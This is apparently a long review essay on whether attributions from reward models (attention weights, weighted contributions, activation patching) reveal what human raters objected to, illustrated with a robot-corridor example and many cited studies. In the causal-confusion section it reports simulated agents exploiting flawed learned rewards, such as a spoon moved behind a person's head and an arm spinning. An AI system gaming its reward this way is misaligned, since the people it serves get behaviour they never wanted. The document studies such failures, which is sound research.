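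The same training worked well on a second dataset, about whether one thing helps or harms another. The most influential word moved from about eighth place to second in the attention ranking, and the share of attention on words ranked above it fell from 78 to 10 percent. Zhong and colleagues suspect the training worked better here because annotators had usually marked only one or two words, while those of the first dataset had marked longer phrases with words the model didn't need. This is encouraging for Karalus's approach of training a reward model's attributions to match raters' marks, but it also means that a match alone doesn't prove the attributions are faithful.

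More recent work on large language models has also found attention a poor guide to what a model does. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why models sometimes use a word after being told not to. When the model chose its word, 1.1 percent of its attention was on the forbidden word in the instruction in cases where it disobeyed, and 1.2 percent in cases where it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.6 percent in both cases. No one could have predicted from attention alone whether the model would obey. The paper calls attention a routing signal, meaning that it shows where a model gets information but not how the model uses it.

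### Contribution and effect in Preference Transformer

Preference Transformer is less vulnerable to this critique than an LSTM classifier. Its weights multiply the step rewards directly, so its score R is exactly the sum of the contributions, Σ wₜrₜ. Shuffling the weights would change the score unless the rewards happened to be similar. The contributions also have a sign, and for this model they are the same as the attributions from attention × gradient, the method that did best in Liu and colleagues' test. The gradient of R with respect to wₜ is rₜ, and multiplying it by wₜ gives wₜrₜ.

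However, a step's contribution to the total is not the same as the effect of what happened at that step. Each reward also depends on earlier steps, so a collision at step 2 can change the reward for arriving at step 4. The attention weights also add up to one, so lowering the weight on a collision raises the total weight on the other steps.

In the corridor example, segment A had weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. The collision contributed −1.8 to a total of −1.6. Suppose that in a rerun without the collision the weights become 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and that the model now gives 2 points instead of 1 for the arrival, because it follows a clean run:

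| Step | With the collision | Without the collision | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets off | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 2: clips the chair, or passes it | 0.6 × −3 = −1.8 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | +1.8 |
| 3: straightens up, or drives on | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 4: arrives | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Total | −1.6 | 0.8 | +2.4 |

The collision's effect on the score is therefore −2.4, not −1.8. The other 0.6 points come from the arrival, which is worth less after a collision. Someone who subtracted only the collision's contribution would expect a total of 0.2 and, with segment B at −0.7, a 0.29 chance that the rater chooses B. The model would predict 0.18.

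The collision is still the most important event despite this gap, but a different model could make it look important when it isn't. Suppose that, in a run where the robot misses the chair but still lurches, the model gives the lurch a weight of 0.6 and a reward of −3, and everything else stays the same. The total is still −1.6. The collision contributes −1.8 whenever it happens, but removing it doesn't change the total because the lurch then contributes −1.8 instead. Kim and colleagues' plots of weights and rewards can't rule out either kind of gap.

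The contributions also depend on where training happened to put the zero point of the rewards. As with a plain sum, adding 3 to every step reward leaves every prediction unchanged. But segment A's rewards become 3, 0, 3 and 4, so the collision's contribution becomes 0.6 × 0 = 0, and the largest contribution is now the arrival's, at 0.8. Two models can therefore make the same prediction for every comparison but give different steps the largest contribution. Adding 3 doesn't change the effect of the collision, because the totals become 1.4 with the collision and 3.8 without it, and the difference is still −2.4.

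So the critique does apply to Preference Transformer, though in a weaker form. The weights and rewards accurately describe how the last step of its calculation produces a total. But an event matters to the score if the total would have been different without it, and the weights and rewards don't show that.

### The same gap inside reward models

*reward-lens*, a library published in April 2026, provides some evidence that contributions and effects can differ widely in the reward models used for language models. The library breaks a score into contributions from the parts of the network. Both models tested, Skywork and ArmoRM, have 32 layers, each with one component that performs attention and one that transforms each position separately. Each component adds its output to a running internal state, and the score is a weighted sum of the final state. Each component's contribution is therefore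 exact, as wₜrₜ is in Preference Transformer.

To measure a component's effect, the library uses activation patching. It runs the model on a preferred response and a rejected one and saves each component's output. It then runs the model on the preferred response again, but replaces one component's output with the one saved from the rejected response. The later layers recalculate using the replaced output, and the change in score shows how much the preferred response's score depended on that component. Repeating this for all 64 components takes about 30 minutes for one pair of responses, while reading off the contributions takes about 10 seconds, so using contributions would save time if they predicted effects.

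The attributions didn't show what the reward model used. The rank correlation between the size of components' contributions and the size of the effects of patching them averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. In one of Skywork's comparisons, a component in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but patching the late components that dominated the contributions had almost no effect. Patching a component in the first layer changed the score by 30.31 points. According to *reward-lens*, the network has parallel paths, so other components can compensate for a missing late one, but nothing later can restore what an early layer failed to supply.

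This is weak evidence about the size of the gap. Each average comes from only three pairs of responses, although other experiments in the paper used about 695. The individual correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125. Replacing the output of the first layer has a huge effect, but every later layer depends on that output, so the effect needn't mean that the model forms its preference in the first layer.

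More importantly, the components are parts of the network, not moments in the input. The last layer processes the whole response, so its contribution doesn't show which sentence raised the score. A method could fail to predict the effect of patching a layer but still correctly predict the effect of deleting a sentence. *reward-lens* does show that a breakdown can add up exactly to the score and still be a poor guide to what the score depends on. The same caution applies to SARM, the reward model that computes its score as a weighted sum of readable features.

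### Attributions as training rewards

Another argument for attributions is that several researchers have used them to reward individual tokens during training, and the resulting language models improved. One might argue that attributions would be useless for this if they didn't identify the tokens that mattered.

In RLHF, a language model often gets a single score after writing hundreds of tokens, which makes it hard to tell which tokens earned the score. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) address this in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with a method called Attention Based Credit, which divides the score among the tokens according to the attention weights in the reward model's last layer. If a four-token response scores 2 and the weights are 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, the tokens get 0.2, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.4. They regard the weights as a form of attribution because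 they show which tokens the reward model focuses on.

Their experiments included a valuable control, which divided the score evenly among the tokens. The table gives the average reward during training:

| Task | Score at the end only | Divided evenly | Divided by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Answering users | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

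When the task was to answer users, using attention to divide the score raised the average reward by 0.77 points, while dividing it evenly raised it by 0.66. Most of the gain must have come from rewarding the model more often, not from choosing which tokens to reward. On summaries, the differences were within the margin of error. The film reviews are better evidence for attention, because it improved the results there while dividing the score evenly made them worse. So the weights carried useful information on that task, in which a few words probably determine most of the score.

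Chan and colleagues also prove that their method is safe, in the sense that a language model that is optimal under the new rewards is also optimal under the original score. The proof defines a running total after t tokens:

Φₜ = r × (α₁ + … + αₜ)

where αₜ is the attention to token t. The extra reward for each token is the amount by which the running total grows, Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁ = αₜr. An earlier theorem shows that adding rewards of this form never changes which behavior is best. But nothing in the proof depends on where the attention falls. Any other way of dividing the score would have the same guarantee, including one that gave most of the reward to commas, so the proof is no evidence that the weights are faithful.

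The method also gives every token's share the same sign as the whole score, so a bad sentence in a good response gets a positive reward, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. *SCAR* (2025) argues more generally that attention only roughly indicates importance, and instead distributes the score among pieces of text according to their Shapley values.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, use attention to weight tokens without a separate reward model. Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference labels by making the tokens of preferred responses more likely and those of rejected responses less likely, with equal weight on every token. Huang and colleagues first ask the language model which of the two responses is better, then weight each token in DPO by how much attention the model's one-letter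 answer gives it. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, was 60.77 percent after this training and 49.02 percent after ordinary DPO. On another test, Arena-Hard, the new method scored slightly lower than ordinary DPO, at 52.06 percent against 53.98 percent.

The gain on AlpacaEval is large, but the weights don't look like reasons for preferring a response. For the less polished of the two trained models, most of the tokens with the highest average weight were words like "True", "Neutral", "False" and "No". These words may matter in a response that answers a yes-or-no question. But they also resemble verdicts, so a model just asked for a verdict might attend to them whether or not they made the response better.

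Huang and colleagues also asked the model to rate the importance of each part of a response from 1 to 5. Training on these weights gave better results than training on attention weights on Arena-Hard (61.41 percent) and slightly worse ones on AlpacaEval (57.95 percent), even though the model produced usable weights for only about a sixth of the data. Since two very different sources of weights can both improve training, an improvement doesn't show which, if either, describes how the model judged the responses. These weights are also only distantly related to human raters' judgments, because the labels came from GPT-4 and a reward model.

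Another method comes closer to measuring effects. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, work with reward models that score each step of a mathematical solution. They define a token's influence as the change in the step's score when a token without content replaces it. Running the model once per token would be slow, so they estimate all the influences together:

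influence of token i ≈ ∂R/∂eᵢ · (eᵢ − e₀)

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the token, and e₀ is the list for the empty token. The formula resembles integrated gradients, but it uses the gradient only at the real input instead of along the whole path, so saturation can still hide an influential token. Each token then gets the step's score plus a bonus proportional to its share of the total influence.

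On seven mathematics benchmarks, a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct averaged 48.0 percent. Adding the step scores raised the average to 50.6 percent, and dividing the bonus among tokens according to their influence raised it to 53.8 percent. Since the step scores were the same in both cases, the second improvement suggests that the attributions contain useful information.

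Yet the version that trained the best model ignores whether a token raised or lowered the score. Suppose a step scores 1 and has two tokens with influences of +0.3 and −0.1. Wu and colleagues drop the minus sign, so the tokens have shares of 0.75 and 0.25. With a bonus of half the step's score, they get rewards of 1.375 and 1.125, and the second token gets a bonus even though it lowered the score. Keeping the sign would reduce its reward to 0.875. When Wu and colleagues tested rewards that kept the sign, average accuracy fell to 52.6 percent. They suggest this may be because the positive and negative amounts within a step are out of balance.

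The results also depended heavily on the choice of empty token. Padding, which rarely appears inside a solution, gave the best result. A marker for the end of a response gave 50.3 percent, slightly worse than not dividing the bonus at all. Both are valid ways to measure the effect of replacing one token with another, but only padding was useful for training.

A training gain is therefore evidence that a set of weights is useful, but weights can be useful without reflecting what the reward model used. Frequent rewards make learning easier even if they are divided evenly. Weights can also direct learning toward tokens or steps that are important for the task but that the reward model never relied on. Gao and colleagues' weights, for example, greatly improved the results even though they came from an expert demonstration and not from the reward model. In Zhong and colleagues' sentiment models,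 training attention to match human marks raised accuracy on the first dataset from 62.4 to 68.7 percent, but the resulting attention was still worse than chance at finding the most influential word.

### Checks on a reward model

The tests in this debate suggest three checks that an auditor can run on a reward model without asking raters for anything more.

The most direct test is to remove what the attribution ranks highest and compare the result with a random removal. For a robot, the auditor would take a few hundred segments, replace the top-ranked step in each with an uneventful one, and record how the score changes. Doing the same with a randomly chosen step shows how much of the change comes from disturbing the input. The auditor should also check the direction of the change, as in Liu and colleagues' test. If the attribution of a collision is −3, removing it should raise the score.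 The auditor could also use several kinds of replacement, in case one of them creates inputs unlike the model's training data.

Random deletion is an easy standard to beat, though, because most steps in a trajectory are uneventful and replacing one with another should change very little. An attribution that just highlighted anything unusual would pass. A harder test compares the top-ranked event with other noticeable events in the same segment, such as the lurch after the collision. The auditor can also use Zhong and colleagues' measure, which counts how far down the ranking the event with the largest effect appears.

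The second check is to retrain the reward model on the same labels from different random starting values. Wiegreffe and Pinter did this eight times. The attention weights were stable for short sentences about films but varied considerably between runs for records of patients without diabetes. They concluded that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights were less remarkable in such cases, since ordinary training already varies the weights a lot.

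That variation is itself a serious problem for someone who wants to learn about raters. Suppose five reward models predict new labels equally well, but three put the most weight on the collision and two on the lurch. Each attribution may be faithful to its own model, but the labels don't determine which event to penalize. An auditor who had trained only one model would have reported an accident of training as the raters' concern. Stable results are less informative, because models trained on the same labels can all learn the same wrong rule. A model with equal weights is worth including in the comparison, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did. If it predicts the labels just as well, there is little reason to interpret the learned weights.

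The third check is whether different attribution methods agree. It is easy to run, and Jain and Wallace's comparison shows how to interpret the results. Attention stood out there because gradients and deletion agreed with each other but not with attention. However, Jain and Wallace warn against treating either gradients or deletion as the truth, and agreement can be misleading. In the example of the robot that hits two chairs, gradients and single deletions would both miss the collisions. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, as occlusion and Shapley values did over the parcel.

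Disagreement between attribution methods is useful mainly because it helps the auditor choose what to test next. If attention highlights the lurch and occlusion highlights the collision, the next test is to edit each event separately.

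## Do reward models respond to the same events as raters?

Even if these checks show that an attribution is faithful, and the reward model does lower segment A's score because the robot clips the chair, the rater may have objected to something else. Very different scoring rules can fit the same labels. Some rules always produce the same totals and differ only in the step where they apply the penalty. Others penalize the wrong event, which is more serious because their totals are wrong whenever that event occurs without the one the rater objected to.

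### One total, many divisions

Labels on other segments help determine which step the model penalizes if each step's score can depend only on that step. They help much less if the score can also depend on earlier steps, as in an LSTM or Preference Transformer. Such a model can detect the collision at step 2 but wait until the last step to deduct for it. It would score segment A as (0, 0, 0, −2) and segment B as (0, 0, 0, −1). The totals are still −2 and −1, so the predicted chance that the rater chooses B is still 0.73. But anyone who reads the step scores will conclude that the rater disliked the robot's arrival, which was the only good thing in the segment.

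More labels on four-step segments can't reveal this, because a model that assigned each segment's whole total to step 4 would make the same prediction as the original model for every pair. A handful of labels on shorter clips would distinguish the two models. If both videos stop after step 2, the original model's scores total −3 for A and 0 for B, so it predicts a 0.95 chance that the rater prefers B. The other model gives both clips 0 and predicts 0.50.

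Using shorter clips doesn't fix the zero point of Preference Transformer's rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward can change the collision's contribution from −1.8 to 0 without affecting any prediction. If the model simply summed the rewards, comparing clips of different lengths would rule out such a shift, because adding 3 to each step would raise a four-step total by 12 and a three-step total by 9. But Preference Transformer weights the rewards, and the weights add up to one for any clip length, so every total rises by 3. Raters would have to provide a zero point another way, perhaps by also judging single clips as good or bad.

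Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much different kinds of data can reveal about a reward function. They call a reward function partially identifiable if several versions of it fit even unlimited data equally well. When the data are comparisons, they assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the reward for a step depends only on the agent's action and the states just before and after it.

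Under these assumptions, the answer depends on what raters compare. If they compare stretches of every length, down to single steps and even an empty stretch, their choices determine the reward for every possible step. If they compare only whole trajectories, credit can still move between steps. Leaving aside discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, the permitted changes have this form:

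new reward = old reward + Φ(state after the step) − Φ(state before the step)

The potential Φ assigns a number to each state. It must be the same for all starting states and zero at the end. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel except for a constant that every trajectory shares, so comparisons between trajectories don't change.

In the corridor, let Φ be 3 while the robot is askew after hitting the chair and 0 otherwise. The reward for the collision becomes −3 + 3 = 0, and the reward for straightening up becomes 0 − 3 = −3. Segment A's scores are now (0, 0, −3, +1), so the penalty falls on the lurch. This model doesn't need a record of earlier steps, because the robot's crooked position is visible. Moving the penalty to the arrival does require a record, since by then the robot looks the same as one that never hit anything. A model that uses history has much more freedom because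 it can assign a different potential to every possible past.

Like the extra rewards in Chan and colleagues' method, these changes never alter which behavior is best, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that an application which only needs the best behavior, such as training an agent, can tolerate them. They are a problem for identifying which moment the rater disliked, because a reward model can be an excellent training signal and still assign its penalties to the wrong steps.

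Developers can recover some of the missing information. Requiring each reward to depend only on the current step rules out a penalty delayed until the arrival, but this helps only if raters judge steps that way. It also helps to vary where clips start and stop and to vary the surroundings, for example by including a corridor where a robot that hits a chair gets stuck and never straightens up. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out something the other allows. Raters' marks on individual steps might well supplement choices in this way, but most of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues studied have similar gaps.

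Their results describe the best case, because real datasets are finite and real raters don't follow the formula exactly. The formula matters because it links the size of a reward to how often raters pick the worse option. If raters never made mistakes, their choices would show that one segment was worse than another, but not by how much.

Measuring how an event changes a segment's total score avoids much of this ambiguity. Replacing the collision with an uneventful step raises segment A's total from −2 to +1 whether the model deducts the three points at step 2, step 3 or step 4. The ambiguity mainly affects people who read step scores or weighted contributions directly, as Kim and colleagues did with the flipping ant.

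### A test with known step rewards

With human raters, nobody knows the true reward for each step, so nobody can check whether a model has divided the total correctly among the steps. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, avoided this problem by writing the reward themselves. In their Key task, an agent moves around a flat area for 100 steps and earns reward for time spent in a treasure zone, but only after passing through another zone to collect a key. The models are given the agent's position and the exact total reward for each training trajectory, but not whether the agent has the key.

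The researchers compared four models. The simplest scores each position alone, so it can't take the key into account. Another is an LSTM that predicts the total so far after each step, and the researchers took the change from one step to the next as that step's score. Its training checks only the final total. The remaining two are LSTMs that produce a score for every step and add the scores up during training, and one of these also has direct access to the current position. The table gives mean squared errors on new trajectories, averaged over ten training runs:

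| Model | Error on totals | Error on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each position alone | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM that predicts the total | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM that adds up step scores | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with direct access to the position | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The model with the lowest error on totals had ten times the best model's error on single steps. It was hardly better at scoring steps than the model that had no information about the key, even though that model's error on totals was more than 20 times as large. We would expect this from the corridor example, because training doesn't penalize the LSTM for adding or removing points at the wrong time as long as the final total is right.

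The exact ratio is uncertain because the 0.010 has a standard error of 0.008, and the difference between 0.360 and 0.391 is well within the margin of error. It is safer to conclude that accuracy on totals is a poor guide to accuracy on steps, since two models can be about equally good at totals while one is much worse at steps.

The best model in Early and colleagues' experiments recovered the step rewards almost perfectly without any labels on individual steps, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to read moments from a reward model. But the setup made this easier, because the labels were exact totals from a program, which contain far more information than a choice between two clips, and the true reward was a sum of step rewards. Early and colleagues also tested the models with some of the labels swapped, and the best one still performed well, but they leave human labels to future work.

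Early and colleagues' results are another reason not to judge step scores by how well an agent learns. On two of the five tasks, agents trained with the best reward model did better than agents trained with the true reward and full information about the hidden conditions. In one of these tasks, a spacecraft had to land, wait and take off again to hover. The researchers suggest that the model's internal record was easier for agents to use, and that some errors in its rewards may have helped.

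### Penalizing the wrong event

In these examples, the models roughly agreed on which trajectories were good. A reward model can also make accurate predictions by relying on something that merely accompanies what the rater cares about. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this with three simulated robots: an arm that reaches for a target, one that feeds a person with a spoon, and one that scratches an itch on a person's arm. A program with access to the true reward labeled 52,326 pairs of trajectories for each task. The researchers checked the reward models on pairs from new trajectories, then trained agents on them:

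| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In nearly all the training trajectories, the spoon approached from the front, so the model could do almost as well using the signed difference. That difference keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and continues behind the head. As a result, the agent moved the spoon behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast movements were slightly correlated with high reward, and the agent folded its arm and spun.

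These failures came from the reward models, not from poor training of the agents. The learned feeding reward averaged 277 for the agent trained on it and only 124 for the agent that fed people well. The agents had found behavior that the models wrongly rewarded.

Gradient maps helped the researchers diagnose the problem. For the reaching task, the map showed that the model rewarded joint speed and, along one axis, distance from the target. The map described the model well enough to explain the spinning, which counts in favor of attributions. But the researchers also knew the true reward, so they could see that the model should not have rewarded speed. Someone with only the labels and the map might have reported that the raters liked fast movements.

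The scratching task is especially relevant to whether reward models detect events. A successful scratch requires contact with the right spot, slightly away from the last contact, without too much force. The model's inputs contained all the information needed to detect a scratch, but more data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant inputs did not produce an agent that could scratch. Performance improved greatly once Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether a scratch had happened. A person watching the video would see the scratch at once, but in the model's original inputs it was a complicated combination of positions and forces, and simpler patterns predicted the labels well enough.

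Missing inputs cause a similar problem. In a separate feeding experiment, the reward model couldn't observe the food, and the agent trained on it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. That agent succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the reward model could observe all the relevant information. An agent that couldn't observe the food but learned from the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time, so the failures came from what the reward model couldn't observe. An attribution for this reward model could never identify the spill, even if every rater had objected to it, and would have to assign the penalty to something else, such as the angle of a joint.

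The labels came from a program, as in Early and colleagues' experiments. The failures are more worrying because the program applied one rule without mistakes. When Tien and colleagues added simulated human errors, accuracy on new pairs stayed high, but the agents did even worse.

### What models learn from human choices

Studies with human labels can't compare a model's rule with the true one. They can compare its scores with people's choices and look for patterns in where the two differ. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, did this for a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which had trained on Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 pairs of conversations. They compared it with an earlier version that had trained only on other data, and also asked GPT-4 Turbo to assess which response in each pair was more helpful or harmless:

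| Did the model's scores match the human choice? | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after training on the dataset | 48% | 86% |
| Only after | 26% | 74% |
| Only before | 8% | 47% |
| Neither before nor after | 18% | 34% |

The last two rows add up to 26 percent of the pairs, a share that Revel and colleagues call "alignment resistance". In these pairs, the model gave the higher score to the response that the rater had rejected, even though it had trained on that choice. The abstract links the figure to the parts of the dataset where language models disagreed with the human labels, but the paper's definition and results apply it to the whole dataset.

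When a reward model and a rater choose different responses, an attribution can't explain the rater's choice, because it explains the model's preference for the other response. An auditor who wants to learn about raters should first check for these pairs and set them aside. Even when the model and the rater agree, their choices may be based on different things.

When a reward model disagrees with a rater, the label may be wrong rather than the model. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73 percent of all pairs, and where it did find one, it often agreed with the reward model over the rater. Revel and colleagues attribute the misalignment partly to noisy labels and to pairs whose responses are nearly indistinguishable. A reward model that doesn't reproduce a rater's careless choice may be closer to what raters usually care about. However, two language models can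 share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that the rater was careless.

Training on the dataset taught the model some of what its designers intended. With other features held constant, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before training and 2.09 points higher afterwards. But the model also responded to tone. When the researchers had a language model rewrite 1 percent of the pairs in a different style without changing their meaning, agreement with the human choices fell from 74 to 71 percent.

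Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, asked whether reward models learn general rules from human choices or just memorize the answers. They trained the same model 25 times on different parts of a dataset, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and absent five times. They then calculated:

memorization = average probability of the human choice when the pair is in training − the same average when it is absent

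If a model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair but only 0.4 otherwise, the score is 0.5. The model gets the training pair right without having learned a rule that would predict the rater's choice. An attribution for that pair might then highlight an unusual phrase that helps the model recognize the pair, even if that phrase didn't influence the rater. Running attributions on pairs outside the training data is therefore safer.

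Most pairs had low memorization scores. The models learned that raters generally favor longer responses and those that do what the user asked, and they predicted new choices well when raters followed this pattern. But they also applied it when raters cared about something else, so they had to memorize many of the cases where raters preferred a short answer or a refusal.

The strength of a rater's preference gave another sign of a mismatch. In PRISM, one of the two datasets, raters scored each response, so the researchers knew how large the gap was. On training pairs, the models did better as the gap grew. On unseen pairs, the size of the gap made almost no difference except at the extremes. If the models had learned what made people feel strongly about a response, one would expect their predictions for new pairs to improve as well. (The training procedure for PRISM used these gaps directly,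 which probably explains part of the effect on training pairs.)

The reward models also relied on details of how the datasets were collected. In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the responses, and the best predictor of whether a reward model would get an unseen pair right was which language models had written the two responses. In the other dataset, Community Alignment, almost all raters with less formal education joined in a second wave of recruitment. The reward models predicted these raters' choices much less well unless they had been trained on data from this group. An attribution for such a model may describe the raters who dominate the training data and be wrong about the rest.

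Verhoeven and colleagues describe their findings as associations rather than causes. The results for unseen pairs are somewhat noisy because only five training runs left out any given pair. Most of the experiments used a model with about a billion parameters, but a smaller set with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Different models, different values

Reward models with similar aims can score the same answers differently, which suggests that they don't mainly reflect what raters care about. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten well-regarded reward models by having each one score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model gave its highest scores to variations on "love" and "wonder". Another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest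 and also favored "opportunity" and "discovery".

The researchers then compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. They asked the models a similar question and had them score more than 7,000 items from the site. Kendall's tau averaged 0.55 between pairs of models and 0.29 between the models and the human ranking. People ranked the universe first, while the models put it at around 320th on average.

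The 0.29 is weak evidence that the models misrepresent their raters. Visitors to the website were a different, self-selected group, they saw pictures, and nobody had told them to reward helpful or harmless answers. The 0.55 is more informative because it doesn't depend on them. Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the training labels, which developers often document poorly. But Christian and colleagues found that models built on the same underlying language model tended to give more similar answers, even after accounting for their positions on a benchmark. For many questions, the models also gave higher scores to more common words. Raters' choices can't fully explain these patterns, so part of what an attribution finds may come from the text used to train the language model before any rater was involved.

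One result seems similar to the misplaced spoon example, but in text. "Black people" placed about 203rd in the human ranking and about 6,600th on average in the models' rankings. Christian and colleagues think names of minority groups probably appear too often in the unsafe responses that raters reject. A rater who rejects a hateful response objects to the hatred, but a model can predict many of these rejections by penalizing the group's name. An attribution that highlighted the name would correctly show what lowered the model's score, but it would badly misrepresent what the rater objected to.

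Raters rarely compare anything like one-word answers, so the models might agree better on ordinary responses, where the labels constrain them more. Still, models with similar benchmark accuracy can evidently differ greatly on other inputs. An auditor who retrains a reward model to see whether its attributions are stable should also try a different underlying language model.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

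A reward model that predicts raters' choices well can still mislead people about what its step scores measure. This would happen if raters judge by regret (how far the agent's actions fell short of the best available ones) instead of by summed reward.

Suppose the delivery robot in segment A sets off too fast to avoid the chair. A collision costs three points and an arrival earns one. Before the robot moves, the best total it can still get is +1, for a clean run. Once it is moving too fast, the best it can get is −2. The regret for a step is:

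regret = best possible total before the step − (reward for the step + best possible total after it)

If raters judge by regret and a developer fits a sum to their choices, the step scores will approximate the negative of this quantity, known as the advantage:

| Step | True reward | Best total before the step | Best total after the step | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets off too fast | 0 | +1 | −2 | −3 |
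| 2: clips the chair | −3 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| 3: straightens up | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 4: arrives | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

The raters cared about both collisions and deliveries, and they blamed the decision to set off because it made the collision unavoidable. The −3 correctly identifies the moment they held against the robot, but not the reason. Someone who took the fitted scores for rewards would wrongly conclude that the raters hated setting off and didn't care about collisions or deliveries. The −3 would therefore be a poor basis for telling the robot's designers that contact with furniture is acceptable.

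*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* explains why this mistake so often goes unnoticed. An agent that treats the exact advantage as its reward will still learn the best behavior. The advantage is just the true reward after a change of the kind that Skalse and colleagues describe, with the best total still possible as the potential Φ. It can even make learning easier, because each step's score already reflects its later consequences. Good results in training therefore can't show which of the two quantities a model has learned. (Errors in a learned advantage can still cause trouble.)

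The evidence that people judge this way comes from an experiment in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, with each outcome expressed as a gain or loss in dollars, and then compared short segments. After the researchers removed people who seemed not to understand the task, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained. On choices held out from fitting, the average penalty for mispredictions was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for summed reward, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The gap between regret and summed reward is roughly the difference between giving the actual choice a probability of 0.57 and giving it 0.54.

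Regret did better, but neither account predicted individual choices very well. The participants had learned exactly what each outcome was worth, and the grid was simple enough for them to spot many bad moves. In unfamiliar tasks, raters may not know what the best action was. With enough of the human labels, both methods led to nearly optimal driving.

The experiment also found that people took account of where a segment started and ended, apart from the rewards within it. The paper gives the example of two clips, one of a car speeding toward a brick wall that stops before the crash, and one of a car that was about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because it contains no damage, but most people would probably prefer the second because they expect the first car to crash after the clip ends. An attribution has to assign the penalty to something in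 the clip, perhaps the last few frames, and a reader could easily mistake that for an objection to how the car looked at that moment.

### How far prediction goes

A reward model that predicts choices it has never seen must have learned something about raters. In the delivery experiment, for example, regret predicted held-out choices better than summed reward did. Such tests can decide between competing explanations whenever the explanations lead to different choices. If raters object to the contact but a model penalizes the lurch, the model will do badly on pairs where a robot clips a chair and recovers smoothly.

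However, ordinary test sets may contain few of these pairs. Suppose that in 95 of 100 test pairs, the robots that lurch are the same ones that clip a chair. The two models make the same predictions for all 95. Even if the model that penalizes the lurch gets the other five wrong, its accuracy is only five percentage points lower. Tien and colleagues' feeding model was 97.6 percent accurate partly because the test trajectories came from the same procedure as the training trajectories, and the spoon nearly always approached from the front in both sets.

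Reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which the suspected events occur separately would be more informative. For the corridor, that means contact without a lurch and a lurch without contact, with other differences kept small. If the model still predicts the raters' choices on these pairs, this is strong evidence that it responds to the same one of the two events as the raters. It doesn't rule out a third event that nobody varied, such as the scraping noise.

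Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users, or all the responses from a particular language model, so that a reward model can't do well just by recognizing the users or the language model. Doing well on a new group of users would suggest that the reward model has learned something they share with the original raters, though it can't match every choice if the raters are inconsistent.

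If two reward models agree on every segment's total, no test set of whole segments can distinguish them, however varied it is. The model that penalizes the robot's arrival would pass along with the one that penalizes the collision. Such a test can support a claim about effects, for instance that removing the collision makes raters more likely to choose segment A, but not the claim that the lowest-scoring step is the one they disliked.

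## Can raters say which moments moved them?

Asking raters to mark the moments that moved them avoids the need to interpret a model's scores, but it works only if raters know what influenced them. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people know this, and researchers have begun to test it on people who judge AI systems.

### Reasons that people infer

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments on how people explain their own judgments and concluded that we may have little or no direct access to the mental processes involved. In one experiment, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. Instead, they cited differences they thought they saw between the stockings.

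On this account, people explain a response by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing their own minds. Nisbett and Wilson expected such explanations to be accurate when the real influence is easy to notice and is a plausible cause, and inaccurate otherwise.

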